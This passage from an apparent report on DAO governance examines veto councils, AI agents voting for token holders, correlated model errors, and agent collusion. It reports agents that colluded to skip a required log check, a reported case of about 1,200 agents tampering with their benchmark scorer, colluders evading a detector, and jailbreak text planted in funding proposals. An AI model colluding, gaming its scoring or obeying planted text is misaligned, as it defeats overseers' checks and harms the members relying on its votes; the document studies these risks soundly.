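The main objection to veto holders is that they put a few people above the voters. Venus's veto holder saved the treasury by overruling a majority of the votes, and could have cancelled an honest decision the same way. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a DAO may end up able to make only the decisions its veto holder tolerates. Veto holders also give attackers a new target, since bribing, threatening or hacking a handful of keyholders may be easier than outvoting thousands of members.

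Adding veto holders doesn't necessarily help, because each extra group that has to agree can also refuse. On the Cardano blockchain, the operators who produce blocks must approve major upgrades by at least 51%, weighted by stake. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) points out that a coalition with more than 49% can therefore block upgrades indefinitely, and describes this as a trade of speed for security.

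ENS has tried to answer the objection by limiting its council's contract to cancelling waiting proposals. The contract can't spend money, make proposals or change what members approved. Some emergency groups have much broader powers. At Moonwell, the lending service that an attacker targeted in March 2026, two of three keyholders can bypass the 24-hour timelock and move control of the markets to another address, according to MEXC's *Moonwell is battling a governance attack* (2026). That allows a very fast rescue, but users have to trust the keyholders with everything the attacker was trying to get.

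A council that can only cancel proposals can still do harm. In 2024, alextnetto.eth described the worst case, in which someone gains control of the council's multisig, removes the other signers and cancels every proposal, including any proposal to abolish the council. The attacker couldn't steal the treasury this way, but could stop anyone from using it and demand payment for giving up the veto.

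For this reason the council's power expires after two years. Anyone can then switch it off without a vote, so a rogue council has no proposal to cancel. Extending the power requires a new decision by the members. Expiry limits how long a captured council can block the DAO's proposals, but the council could still prevent the DAO from paying anyone for as long as two years.

ENS also limits the grounds for a veto. The council may not cancel a proposal just because it is controversial or unpopular. It may, for example, cancel one that passed only because of votes acquired through fraud, a flash loan or vote buying, or one that sends a significant part of the treasury to someone who isn't accountable to the DAO for how they use it. The second ground would cover an attacker who had bought every vote openly, and probably Compound's Proposal 289, since only the group behind it could have withdrawn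 the money. If the council blocks a change to the core contracts because somebody bought the vote, it must publish its evidence.

The software can't check any of these grounds. It enforces the five signatures, the expiry date and the rule that members can only cancel, but it would let five members cancel an honest budget. ENS relies on law and reputation to enforce the grounds. The election rules, drafted by katherine.eth (2026), required members to pass background checks and sign a binding agreement with the ENS Foundation, and ENS has a procedure for removing anyone who knowingly exceeds the mandate.

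Members also elect the council. In July 2026, 14 candidates stood for eight seats. Voters ranked them and could place an option called "none below" above anyone they considered unfit. The count compared every pair of candidates, and a candidate who lost to "none below" couldn't take a seat. But votes were counted by token, so anyone with more than half of the votes cast could have decided every comparison and chosen the whole council.

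The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026) reports an estimate that Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, controls about 3.26 million tokens, roughly half of all those delegated. In June a plan to renew the old security council won an off-chain poll, then failed in the binding vote after Johnson voted against it. He said he supported a renewal, but not with those members. The old council's power was due to lapse on 24 July, and for several weeks ENS had no agreed replacement.

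Johnson then stood for the new council and won a seat. He also wrote the proposal that gave the council its power and put it to a vote on the day he published it, because time was running out. One delegate complained that members should have had at least 12 hours to read it first. The proposal passed with a few days to spare.

Johnson has only one of the new council's eight signatures, and another member, Alex Netto, has been among the sharpest critics of efforts to concentrate power at ENS. If Johnson used his votes to pass something harmful, five of the other seven members could cancel it. But the council's power expires in July 2028, and if Johnson still has as many votes then, he could block its renewal again.

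## AI agents as voters and delegates in DAOs

A timelock or a veto helps only if somebody reads the proposal in time. Small holders rarely find reading proposals worth the effort, but an AI agent could do it for them cheaply. At BonkDAO, the transfer was visible in the proposal for six days, and a few large holders with such agents might have prevented the loss.

What an agent does for turnout depends on how much of the decision the holder gives up:

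| Arrangement | Who decides each vote | What holders still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The holder | Read the advice and vote |
| Personal voter | An agent that follows one holder's preferences | Check how it votes and correct it |
| Shared delegate | One agent, for everyone who assigns it their votes | Notice bad votes and choose another delegate |
| Agents-only body | Agents, with no human review | Change the agents or the rules, if they still can |

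An AI adviser saves token holders reading time, but they still have to vote. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites a simulation by Chen and colleagues in which AI recommendations raised turnout by around 40%. If that means 40% more votes, a DAO with 5% turnout would reach 7%.

Personal voters and shared delegates could raise turnout more, because they vote every time. But in many DAOs they can vote only with tokens that holders have registered or delegated, which are often a small share of the total. House of Stake, which runs governance for the NEAR blockchain, has explored an assistant that would help holders lock and delegate their tokens, summarise proposals and perhaps vote autonomously. Help with locking and delegating may raise turnout more than autonomous voting would.

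### Agreement with past votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agent would have voted on 3,383 past proposals at eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, it gathered the text, similar past proposals, the mood of the forum discussion, the vote count so far and changes in the token's price. It then had to choose the option that would most help the DAO's long-term growth.

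The agent's choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time. Human voters who had voted at least five times were on the winning side 76.6% of the time on average. The gap is smaller in the paper's breakdown by type of proposal, where human agreement averages about 88%.

To test whether the agent was just copying the running vote, Capponi and colleagues also had it decide on each proposal as it first appeared, without the discussion or the vote count. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes, so copying explains very little of its agreement with them.

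The high score probably has more to do with how one-sided the votes were. The winning side held 94% of the voting power on average. The agent matched the outcome on 99% of two-option proposals that called for a change, but on only 64% of other two-option proposals. Falk and colleagues found that almost all binding proposals pass. If that also holds for the off-chain votes in this test, an agent that approved every change would have scored about as well.

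In the 156 votes where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome 54% of the time. In those with only two options, it matched 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Across these close votes, it agreed with 67% of voters but only 45% when voters are weighted by tokens, so it sided with small holders more often than with large ones. This might help against a single large holder, though an attacker can also split tokens across many addresses to look like many small holders.

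Capponi and colleagues also report that token prices rose about as often after the agent's choices as after the DAOs' own decisions. The agent nearly always made the same choice as the DAOs, so the two rates could hardly have differed much.

None of this measures resistance to capture. If an attacker wins a vote, an agent that voted with the attacker gets credit for matching the outcome. Suppose a DAO passes 200 proposals and two of them are thefts. An agent that approves everything matches 100% of outcomes, even though it voted for both thefts. Replacing GPT-4o mini with one of the much stronger models now available wouldn't fix the measure. A more useful test would mix known attacks with ordinary proposals, as Sigma Prime did with Aave's team, and count how many attacks the agent rejects and how many honest proposals it blocks.

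The agent in *DAO-AI* would also have been at a disadvantage in such a test. It received each proposal's title and text but not the code, so it could not have caught a swap like the one at Tornado Cash. An attacker can also influence some of its other evidence, such as the running vote and the tone of the forum.

### The QOC plan and decisions without people

Jansen and Verdot want DAOs to score proposals instead of just voting yes or no. In their scheme, named after its parts (question, option and criteria), voters rate from 0 to 100 how well each option meets each criterion, and the DAO gives each criterion a weight:

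*score of an option = sum of (weight of each criterion × the option's rating on it)*

Suppose a DAO gives benefit a weight of 60 and security a weight of 40. Approving a proposal scores 80 for benefit and 20 for security, for a weighted total of 5,600. Rejecting it scores 30 and 90, for a total of 5,400, so the proposal passes. With equal weights of 50, rejection would win by 6,000 to 5,000. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide close cases before anyone has seen the proposals.

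The plan has three steps. First, members do the rating. Next, AI agents representing groups such as users or experts do the rating, and members make the final decision. Finally, the DAO adopts the agents' result without human review.

The system can limit manipulation by discarding ratings far from the average. This works against a few dishonest raters, but if an attacker controls most of the ratings, the average will be close to the attacker's ratings and the filter would discard the honest ones.

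Jansen and Verdot tested the scoring method on 102 past decisions at PowerDAO, which had approved 70 proposals and rejected 32. They also calculated a penalty score for each model, counting 10 points for approving a proposal that the DAO had rejected and 1 point for rejecting one that it had approved. The last two rows of the table apply the same calculations to voters that don't read the proposals.

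| Voter | Matched the DAO | Approved what the DAO rejected | Rejected what the DAO approved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 68 of 102 | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56 of 102 | 8 | 38 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 53 of 102 | 3 | 46 | 76 |
| Always approves | 70 of 102 | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Always rejects | 32 of 102 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Always voting yes would have matched the DAO's decisions more often than any model did. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's caution may still be preferable where wrong approvals are costly, but by their cost measure, rejecting every proposal would have scored slightly better than GPT-5 did.

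Given the same proposals and criteria, GPT-4-mini approved 76 proposals, GPT-5-mini 40 and GPT-5 27. In a DAO at the third step, whoever chose the model could cut approvals by almost two-thirds by switching from GPT-4-mini to GPT-5, without any member voting on the switch.

MIT Media Lab's *Designing a Fair Curb-Use Policy* records a decision that agents made alone, about parking and deliveries in a fictional city. The system asked each model eight times. GPT-5.6 Luna chose stronger enforcement of the existing rules six times, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose fees that vary with demand six times. A third model, Grok 4.5, timed out. The two leading options tied, and the system declared the fees the winner. People could have voted too, but none did, so that result stood. The decision had no real consequences, but in a DAO a tie-breaking rule or a failed connection could determine who gets the money.

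### Event Horizon at Arbitrum

Arbitrum has run a live trial of personal AI voters. In 2024 its members agreed to delegate 7 million ARB from the treasury for one year to Event Horizon, a project that lets small holders vote together as a bloc. At the price Event Horizon later quoted, those tokens were worth about $3.5 million. The idea was that people would vote if each had more influence.

By Event Horizon's own count, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal during the first six months. In 2025 it gave each user an agent. After the user answers a few questions, which takes less than two minutes, the agent votes on every proposal until told otherwise. Users can see each vote in advance and overrule it. Within two weeks of the switch, the number of voters had risen to about 150.

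This is the best evidence so far that agents get more people represented, but the agents added no tokens to Arbitrum's turnout, because the same 7 million tokens were available whether 15 people or 150 agents directed them. Some delegates also wanted better figures. After a later ballot in the pool drew 212 votes, one team pointed out that nobody could tell how many came from agents directed by people and how many from agents acting alone.

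The trial's one recorded failure was a Sybil attack just before Event Horizon moved all voting to agents. Someone voted under several identities in a ballot with about 30 voters. If a simple majority decides how the block votes, 16 identities could have directed all 7 million tokens. Event Horizon blamed a troll and an identity check that was too lenient. Because the attack relied on fake voters, it doesn't show that any agent voted badly.

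Event Horizon then began tracking users' IP addresses, blocking services that hide them, and looking for similarities in what users told their agents. It can freeze groups of agents that look suspicious. It acknowledged that these measures centralised the pool, but considered them justified because users had not paid for their votes. The operator can now read every voter's instructions and shut voters out, so someone who captured the operator would not need fake identities to influence the pool's votes. A multisig can still veto those votes.

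Event Horizon also offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and its block was likely to decide the result. That would protect Arbitrum from a captured pool, but it would also stop an honest pool from defeating an attacker in a close vote.

In May 2025 Arbitrum's delegates voted on whether to keep the delegation, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. Many who explained their votes on the forum favoured the cut because they had approved a project to involve small holders, not an experiment with AI. LobbyFi planned to sell its own block of votes in that ballot for 2.5 ether.

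Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents voting with 95% accuracy would represent people better than ten humans voting with perfect accuracy. The 95% figure is hypothetical. It planned to ask users whether they agreed with their agents' votes, and otherwise to assume that people who keep using an agent are satisfied with it. But Yoroi's experience on Cardano suggests that these users may simply not be paying attention. Nobody has yet measured how often token holders check on their AI voters.

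### Cybergov at Polkadot

*Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* is Karim's application to a Web3 Foundation programme that delegates votes on Polkadot. It proposes letting three language models cast those votes. One model would prioritise growth, another the treasury and developer activity, and the third security. The system would vote for or against a proposal only if at least two models agreed, and would otherwise abstain.

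The foundation accepted. *Cybergov V0*, Karim's technical account, describes a system that collects proposals and votes on them with no human step in between, and that took one person 10 to 15 hours to build. The system publishes each model's inputs and outputs and records a digital fingerprint of them on the blockchain, so outsiders can detect tampering. It abstains when a proposal relies heavily on linked documents, because somebody could change those documents after the vote.

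Karim's case for using three models is that a majority of them should be right more often than any one. If each is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent:

*chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³*

A majority vote of three models that are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% if they always made the same mistakes. Cybergov's three models have different instructions, but they all read a version of the proposal prepared by another language model, so anything that version leaves out or distorts affects all of them.

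*Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (Blockchain.News, 2025) reports that the foundation decided to close the programme after the round that included Cybergov. Both live trials therefore depended on temporary delegations from an institution, and it is unconfirmed whether the agents in either trial still vote. NEAR's House of Stake has a research partnership with Stanford OpenLab to develop prototypes, which its members would then evaluate. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers and 20 industry projects on AI agents and blockchains, and finds only isolated studies of agents in governance.

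### Buterin's personal voters

Vitalik Buterin has both warned against AI governance and proposed a version of it. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes his September 2025 prediction that if an AI allocates funding, people will put "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. It can work because a language model reads its instructions and a funding proposal as one stream of text, and may mistake part of the proposal for instructions.

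In January 2026, Vitalik Buterin called token voting vulnerable to capture and suggested AI as a remedy for decision fatigue (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). A month later he proposed giving each token holder a personal AI model, trained on their past messages and stated values, to vote for them. These agents would replace delegation to large token holders and would vote in private, according to a CoinDesk report republished by MEXC.

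The two positions are compatible. When a single AI controls a budget, a proposal only has to fool that AI to get the money. Under Buterin's plan, it would have to fool a majority of agents with different owners and values. But if most of those agents run on the same model, the same text might sway many of them.

Neither Event Horizon nor Cybergov reports a proposal that manipulated its agents. Karim expected attempts but had not decided how the system should handle them. Event Horizon's agents read forum discussions as well as proposals, so anyone who can post a comment can add to what the agents read. One Arbitrum delegate cited how easily agents can be fooled as a reason to cut Event Horizon's votes.

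Even if agents vote in secret, holders could sell control of the agents themselves, much as people on Idena sold control of their accounts.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's account of the problem but argues that people should cast the votes themselves, using cryptography to keep them secret. BeTrueCore is promoting its own voting system. But secrecy alone would leave people with as much to read as before. An adviser that alerted token holders only to large payments and changes of control would give them much less to read. The monitoring software in the hyUSD case played roughly this role.

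## Copies, shared errors and collusion in groups of AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, which could post, comment and vote on one another's contributions. Within days it had 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz got into the site's database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

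Moltbook set no limit on registrations and had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script. If it had decided a question by giving each agent one vote, one person could have registered enough agents to outvote everyone else. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) adds that the site couldn't detect when one account controlled hundreds of agents.

Later data seem to contradict this. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected posts and profiles until 9 March and found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents. All but eight had a single agent, and the researchers concluded that nobody was running a fleet. Part of the difference is that Wiz counted every registered agent, whereas the later study covered the roughly 120,000 that posted. Some people may also have opened several X accounts just to register agents, since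 about 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of common control, such as identical posts, matching hours of activity and numbered names. It found at least one sign in 13.7% of 27,270 agents, but three or more in only 20 agents. A single sign is weak evidence, since an agent replying to its own posts counted as one, so the true share of agents under common control could be lower than 13.7%. It could also be higher, because a careful operator would leave fewer signs.

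Even agents with different owners may follow instructions from the same source. Moltbook's agents fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. When the site redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Owners also write their own configuration files (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), but whoever edits the shared checklist can change the behavior of all the agents at once.

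Charging for each identity might help. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a theoretical study of communities that trade favours for tokens, finds that a modest cost per extra identity would often deter people from creating them. But an extra identity in those communities gives its owner only slightly more opportunity to earn tokens, while one that helps decide how a group spends $10 million may be worth far more. Proof-of-personhood checks don't solve the problem if the person behind each agent can sell control of it.

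### Nine agents and two opinions

Even if every agent in a group has a different owner, a majority vote is much less reliable when the agents make the same mistakes.

Take nine agents that are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five err on the same question:

*chance of a wrong majority = sum, for k from 5 to 9, of (ways to choose k agents out of 9) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ*

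If nine agents each answer wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.09% of the time, or on one question in 1,100. If all nine always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

Current models seem to be closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into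 a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = number of voters ÷ (1 + (number of voters − 1) × average correlation)*

Nine voters are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, three voters, the number Cybergov used at Polkadot, are equivalent to about 1.7, and adding more models could not bring the total above 2.6.

Now suppose that the nine agents in the first example have this correlation because they all give the same answer on 39% of questions and err independently on the rest:

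| How the nine agents' errors are related | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.09% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | About 4% |
| Always the same | 10% |

The middle figure depends on how the shared errors are distributed. If questions instead vary smoothly in difficulty, a common statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about 7%.

In Kohli's test, the majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent.

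Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Two models from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. People did better, and Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be readings that the models share and most people don't. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on a separate test with definite answers.

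*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share errors. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a group can't use that unless it can tell which model is right on each question.

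Nobody was trying to mislead the models in these tests, but an attacker who wants a proposal approved can look for wording that misleads one widely used model. The same wording would probably often mislead other models with similar weaknesses, but correlations between ordinary errors don't measure how often.

### Whether debate helps

If agents discuss a question before they vote, those with good arguments can correct the others, but bad arguments also have more ways to spread.

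*Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with majority voting in groups of five agents running on small Qwen and Llama models. Debate beat a single agent, but in most cases voting did about as well. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that three rounds of debate raised accuracy only a little and made groups more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer than if each agent had reconsidered alone. Over twelve rounds, the effective number of independent voters fell.

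In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed stronger and weaker models. Agents often abandoned a correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning, and accuracy sometimes fell even when the stronger models were in the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppressed agents' own corrections. But an agent that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time, so conformity helps when most of the group starts out right.

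*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines a formula for this conformity by De Marzo, Castellano and García. If the lead is the majority's share of opinions minus the minority's, then:

*chance that an agent adopts the majority's opinion = ½ × (tanh(β × lead) + 1)*

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. With a β of 2, a group split 55 to 45 moves to about 60 to 40 after every agent has reconsidered once, and to about 69 to 31 after a second round. When β is below 1, the lead shrinks.

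β can fall below 1 as a group grows. This happened at about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B, while more capable models still followed the majority in groups of around 1,000. Using more capable models therefore doesn't remove the pressure to conform, and may extend it to larger groups. An attacker who supplies the first few opinions could benefit from the same process that lets honest agents reach agreement.

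### Agreement when some members are faulty

Computer scientists have studied since around 1980 how a group can agree when some of its members fail or lie. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical result for a group in which everyone can message everyone else and messages arrive on time. A procedure that guarantees agreement despite *f* faulty members exists only if the group has enough members in total:

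*members ≥ 3f + 1*

A group of three can't reliably agree if one member lies. Suppose A tells B to approve, and C tells B that A said to reject. Either A sent different messages or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which. A fourth member gives B another report of what A said, so B can follow the majority of the three messages. In general, fewer than a third of the members can be faulty, so a group of ten can withstand three faulty members and a group of 100 can withstand 33.

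The guarantee holds only if the number of faulty members stays within the limit, and copies make that hard to ensure. If an attacker adds ten agents to an honest group of ten, the group of 20 can withstand six faulty members, but ten are faulty. An attacker might not need to add agents. If five of the original ten run on the same model and one document misleads that model, all five fail together, and a group of ten can withstand only three faulty members.

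The theory also assumes that honest members follow a fixed procedure, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. With no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with everyone agreeing on a number that one of them had started with.

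Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Today's leading models are much stronger than these two and would probably do better. Success also fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Just telling Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present cut their success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs, groups mostly failed to agree and rarely settled on a bad result. But the saboteurs were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment can't show how easily they could have steered the groups toward a bad one. Blocking agreement is only a nuisance when a group can wait, but it becomes a serious threat when the group must act by a deadline, for example to stop a theft.

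Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In theory, the group could have withstood seven saboteurs. In one set of runs, the honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs without saboteurs, one of ten with two saboteurs, and three of ten with four. They then added a filter that discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each agent sees them. If the proposals are 3, 22, 24, 25 and 48 and *f* is 1, the agent sees only 22, 24 and 25. With the filter, the honest agents agreed almost every time.

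The filter worked so well partly because the saboteurs proposed extreme values, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur who proposed moderate values could get past it. The filter also needs answers that can be put in order, so it suits setting a budget better than a yes-or-no vote on who controls it.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents kept performing well on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members. That is more malicious members than the classical limit allows, but the theorem still holds because it concerns what a procedure can guarantee against any behaviour, and these attackers tried only some behaviours. An agent can ignore six wrong answers to a mathematics problem because it can check the answer itself, but it cannot verify in the same way whether a project should be funded.

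In systems where one agent proposes an answer and the others vote to approve it, a quorum may approve a poor answer even though other members have better ones, as Jo and Park (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. They instead have several agents score every answer, and combine the scores in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. If each evaluator gives an answer a single score, this amounts to taking the median. For example, if three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 82 and 85 and two dishonest ones score it 0, the average drops to 49 but the median is 80. Replacing one of the honest evaluators with a third dishonest one would lower the median to 0, so the method needs an honest majority, which enough copies of a dishonest agent can overturn.

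### Committed minorities and manufactured agreement

A minority can sometimes change what a whole group does by refusing to change its own behaviour. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose a word and score points if the words match. Over many rounds, the group usually settles on one word. The researchers then add agents that always use another word, and measure how many it takes to make everyone else switch. In human groups, it took about 25% of the group.

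In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 10,000 agents from the recorded tendencies of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The share of committed agents needed to sway a group depended heavily on their position in the network. On the network with the most unequal distribution of connections, the median was 16% if the committed agents were placed at random, 35% if they had few connections, and 3% if they had the most. For most of the models, groups in which every agent could meet every other were harder to sway than networks, so tests on fully mixed groups may overstate how robust agents are.

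Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice also depends on the two options. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some groups switched with no committed agents. A group that resists one alternative in a test may therefore still give in to another, and no single percentage of honest agents makes every group safe.

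These agents had good reason to follow others, because they scored only by matching. The results probably apply best to conventions, such as which tool or source a group uses by default. An agent that loses something when its group makes a bad decision has more reason to hold out.

Agents that treat agreement as evidence are also vulnerable to "manufactured consensus", which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. A coordinated group repeats a claim through accounts that appear independent. In the paper's example, a seller's agents bid and comment at an auction until a real buyer concludes that the item must be valuable, despite having learned nothing new about it. The researchers propose recording what evidence changed each agent's view, so that an auditor can check whether ten reports really come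 from ten sources. They argue for this design but don't test it.

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated 900 ordinary agents and 100 colluding ones on a social network and in an online shop. All ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Colluders without a leader did more damage than those that took orders from one, apparently because they tried a wider range of approaches. A leaderless group also has no single organiser whose removal could stop it.

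A detector that reviewed each agent's behaviour was right about 94.7% of the time early on and 91.3% later, as the remaining colluders learned to look more ordinary. Even the early figure was only a modest improvement, because a detector that flagged nobody would have been right 90% of the time at the start.

Agents outside the laboratory may influence one another less. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified about 65% of comments on Moltbook as having no argumentative connection to the post above them, and only 0.01% as disagreeing with it. Agents that barely respond to each other are hard to persuade, but they would also be poor at challenging a bad proposal.

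### Collusion between agents

Agents can also coordinate against the people they work for. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that agents can collude when they have an incentive or a private channel. Simpler pricing programs that used no language model had already learned to keep prices high in simulated markets without being told to.

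*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested whether such habits last. Its agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and were supposed to receive a complete log before accepting a verdict. Agents that had previously colluded to skip this check accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without the log, while agents with no such history accepted 5 of 60. In any group that relies on one agent to check another, a verdict may therefore carry both signatures even though neither agent checked it.

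The habit of colluding didn't spread far into the agents' other behavior. When an auditor asked, the colluding agents admitted that the log had not arrived, and none covered for a partner. In only 2 of 27 episodes did they accept work they had been told might be wrong, compared with none of 27 for fresh agents. These results come from exploratory tests on one model, but they suggest that direct questions can expose some kinds of collusion.

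Passaro and colleagues cite a larger case that reportedly happened outside a planned experiment, in July 2026. By their account, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored them on a benchmark. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no vote, but it is evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their operator didn't ask for.

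None of these experiments offered agents money for their votes. Dal Bó's argument about cheap bribes would apply to an agent that tries to maximise its own income, but an agent that follows its owner's instructions might refuse a payment or report it. The owner could still accept the payment and change the agent's instructions.

### How the blockchain failures carry over

In the table below, "observed" means that something has happened in a working system, "tested" means that researchers have produced it in an experiment or simulation, and "conjectured" means that it is an inference from DAOs.

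| Failure in DAOs | Likely counterpart among AI agents | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person uses many addresses | One operator runs many agents | Observed | Moltbook's registrations, though no binding vote depended on them |
| Borrowed votes | Briefly hired agents or stolen credentials | Conjectured | Wiz found usable credentials for every Moltbook agent, but there is no known case of a captured vote |
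| Whales | One operator or model provider stands behind most of the votes | Tested for shared errors, conjectured for deliberate control | Nine models were worth about two independent votes |
| Abstention | Principals don't watch how their agents vote | Conjectured | Nobody has measured how often owners check |
| Members approve a misleading proposal | Agents obey text planted in what they read | Observed as attempts, conjectured for votes | *When Agents Talk* documents campaigns of this kind on Moltbook |
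| A small bloc wins because others are passive | A committed minority sways the group | Tested | Naming-game simulations |
| Holders coordinate in private | Agents collude | Tested, and reportedly observed | *Sticky Collusion* and the incident at OpenAI |
| Vote buying | Side payments to agents or their owners | Conjectured | No known experiment or case |

Hired agents resemble borrowed tokens because the person who directs the vote doesn't have to live with the result. Algithami (2026) notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that whoever holds an account's signing key controls its assets, so a key works more like cash than like a permission that someone can withdraw. Stealing a credential is cheaper than borrowing tokens because the thief posts no collateral and pays no interest. Outside blockchains, though, an operator can usually cancel a credential as soon as it learns of the theft.

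The comparison between model providers and whales is looser. A whale loses money if its votes damage the DAO, but a model provider may have no stake in a particular group. An update made for other reasons could suddenly change how most of the group votes. A provider that tried to sway a vote would also risk its business with every other customer.

Abstention can also have a different cause among agents. Moltbook's agents seldom voted on comments, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the agents' checklist, which included commenting but not voting. If voting is on the checklist, turnout could reach 100% while no owner is watching. In a DAO, members can at least tell from low turnout that few people are watching.

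Agents' votes are much easier to investigate than token holders' votes, because operators can record what the agents read, inspect their instructions and run the same decision again. If a vote looks suspicious, an investigator can repeat it without one agent's messages and see whether the result changes. Nobody can rerun Compound's Proposal 289 with the same voters to find out whether an earlier warning would have changed the result. Testing agents this way takes many runs because their outputs vary, and an agent's recorded explanation may not be the real reason for its vote.

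Only someone with access to the agents can do this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes groups run by one organisation, groups run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent knows how many there are and can read all their logs. When several organisations take part, each can inspect only its own agents unless the rules give it access to the others. In an open network like Moltbook, an investigator may not know whom to ask.

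## Rules proposed for decisions by groups of agents

In October 2026, Ethereum's public repository of standards gained a draft set of rules for groups of agents that decide by vote. The draft is an ERC, a type of standard that lets smart contracts from different developers work together. Anyone can propose an ERC, which then moves through Draft, Review, Last Call and Final. Developers don't have to follow an ERC, even a final one, and its inclusion in the repository doesn't mean the editors endorse it.

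### ERC-8436 separates deciding from acting

The October draft is ERC-8436, the Agent Collective Decision Framework, which also covers groups that include people or smart contracts. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two registries that record a group's policies, the issues before it, its ballots and the results. The draft includes voting procedures and appeals, but EconoTimes doesn't report how the draft weights votes or who hears an appeal.

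The registries can't move money. Another contract, such as one that holds a treasury, relies on the recorded decision and carries out an action it has committed to. DAOs that vote off-chain already separate voting from execution, but their keyholders can refuse to help with a theft, whereas a contract blocks one only if its code includes a check that does so. A group that used ERC-8436 would still need a delay or a veto holder in the contract that acts. BonkDAO had no timelock and lost its treasury as soon as the vote closed.

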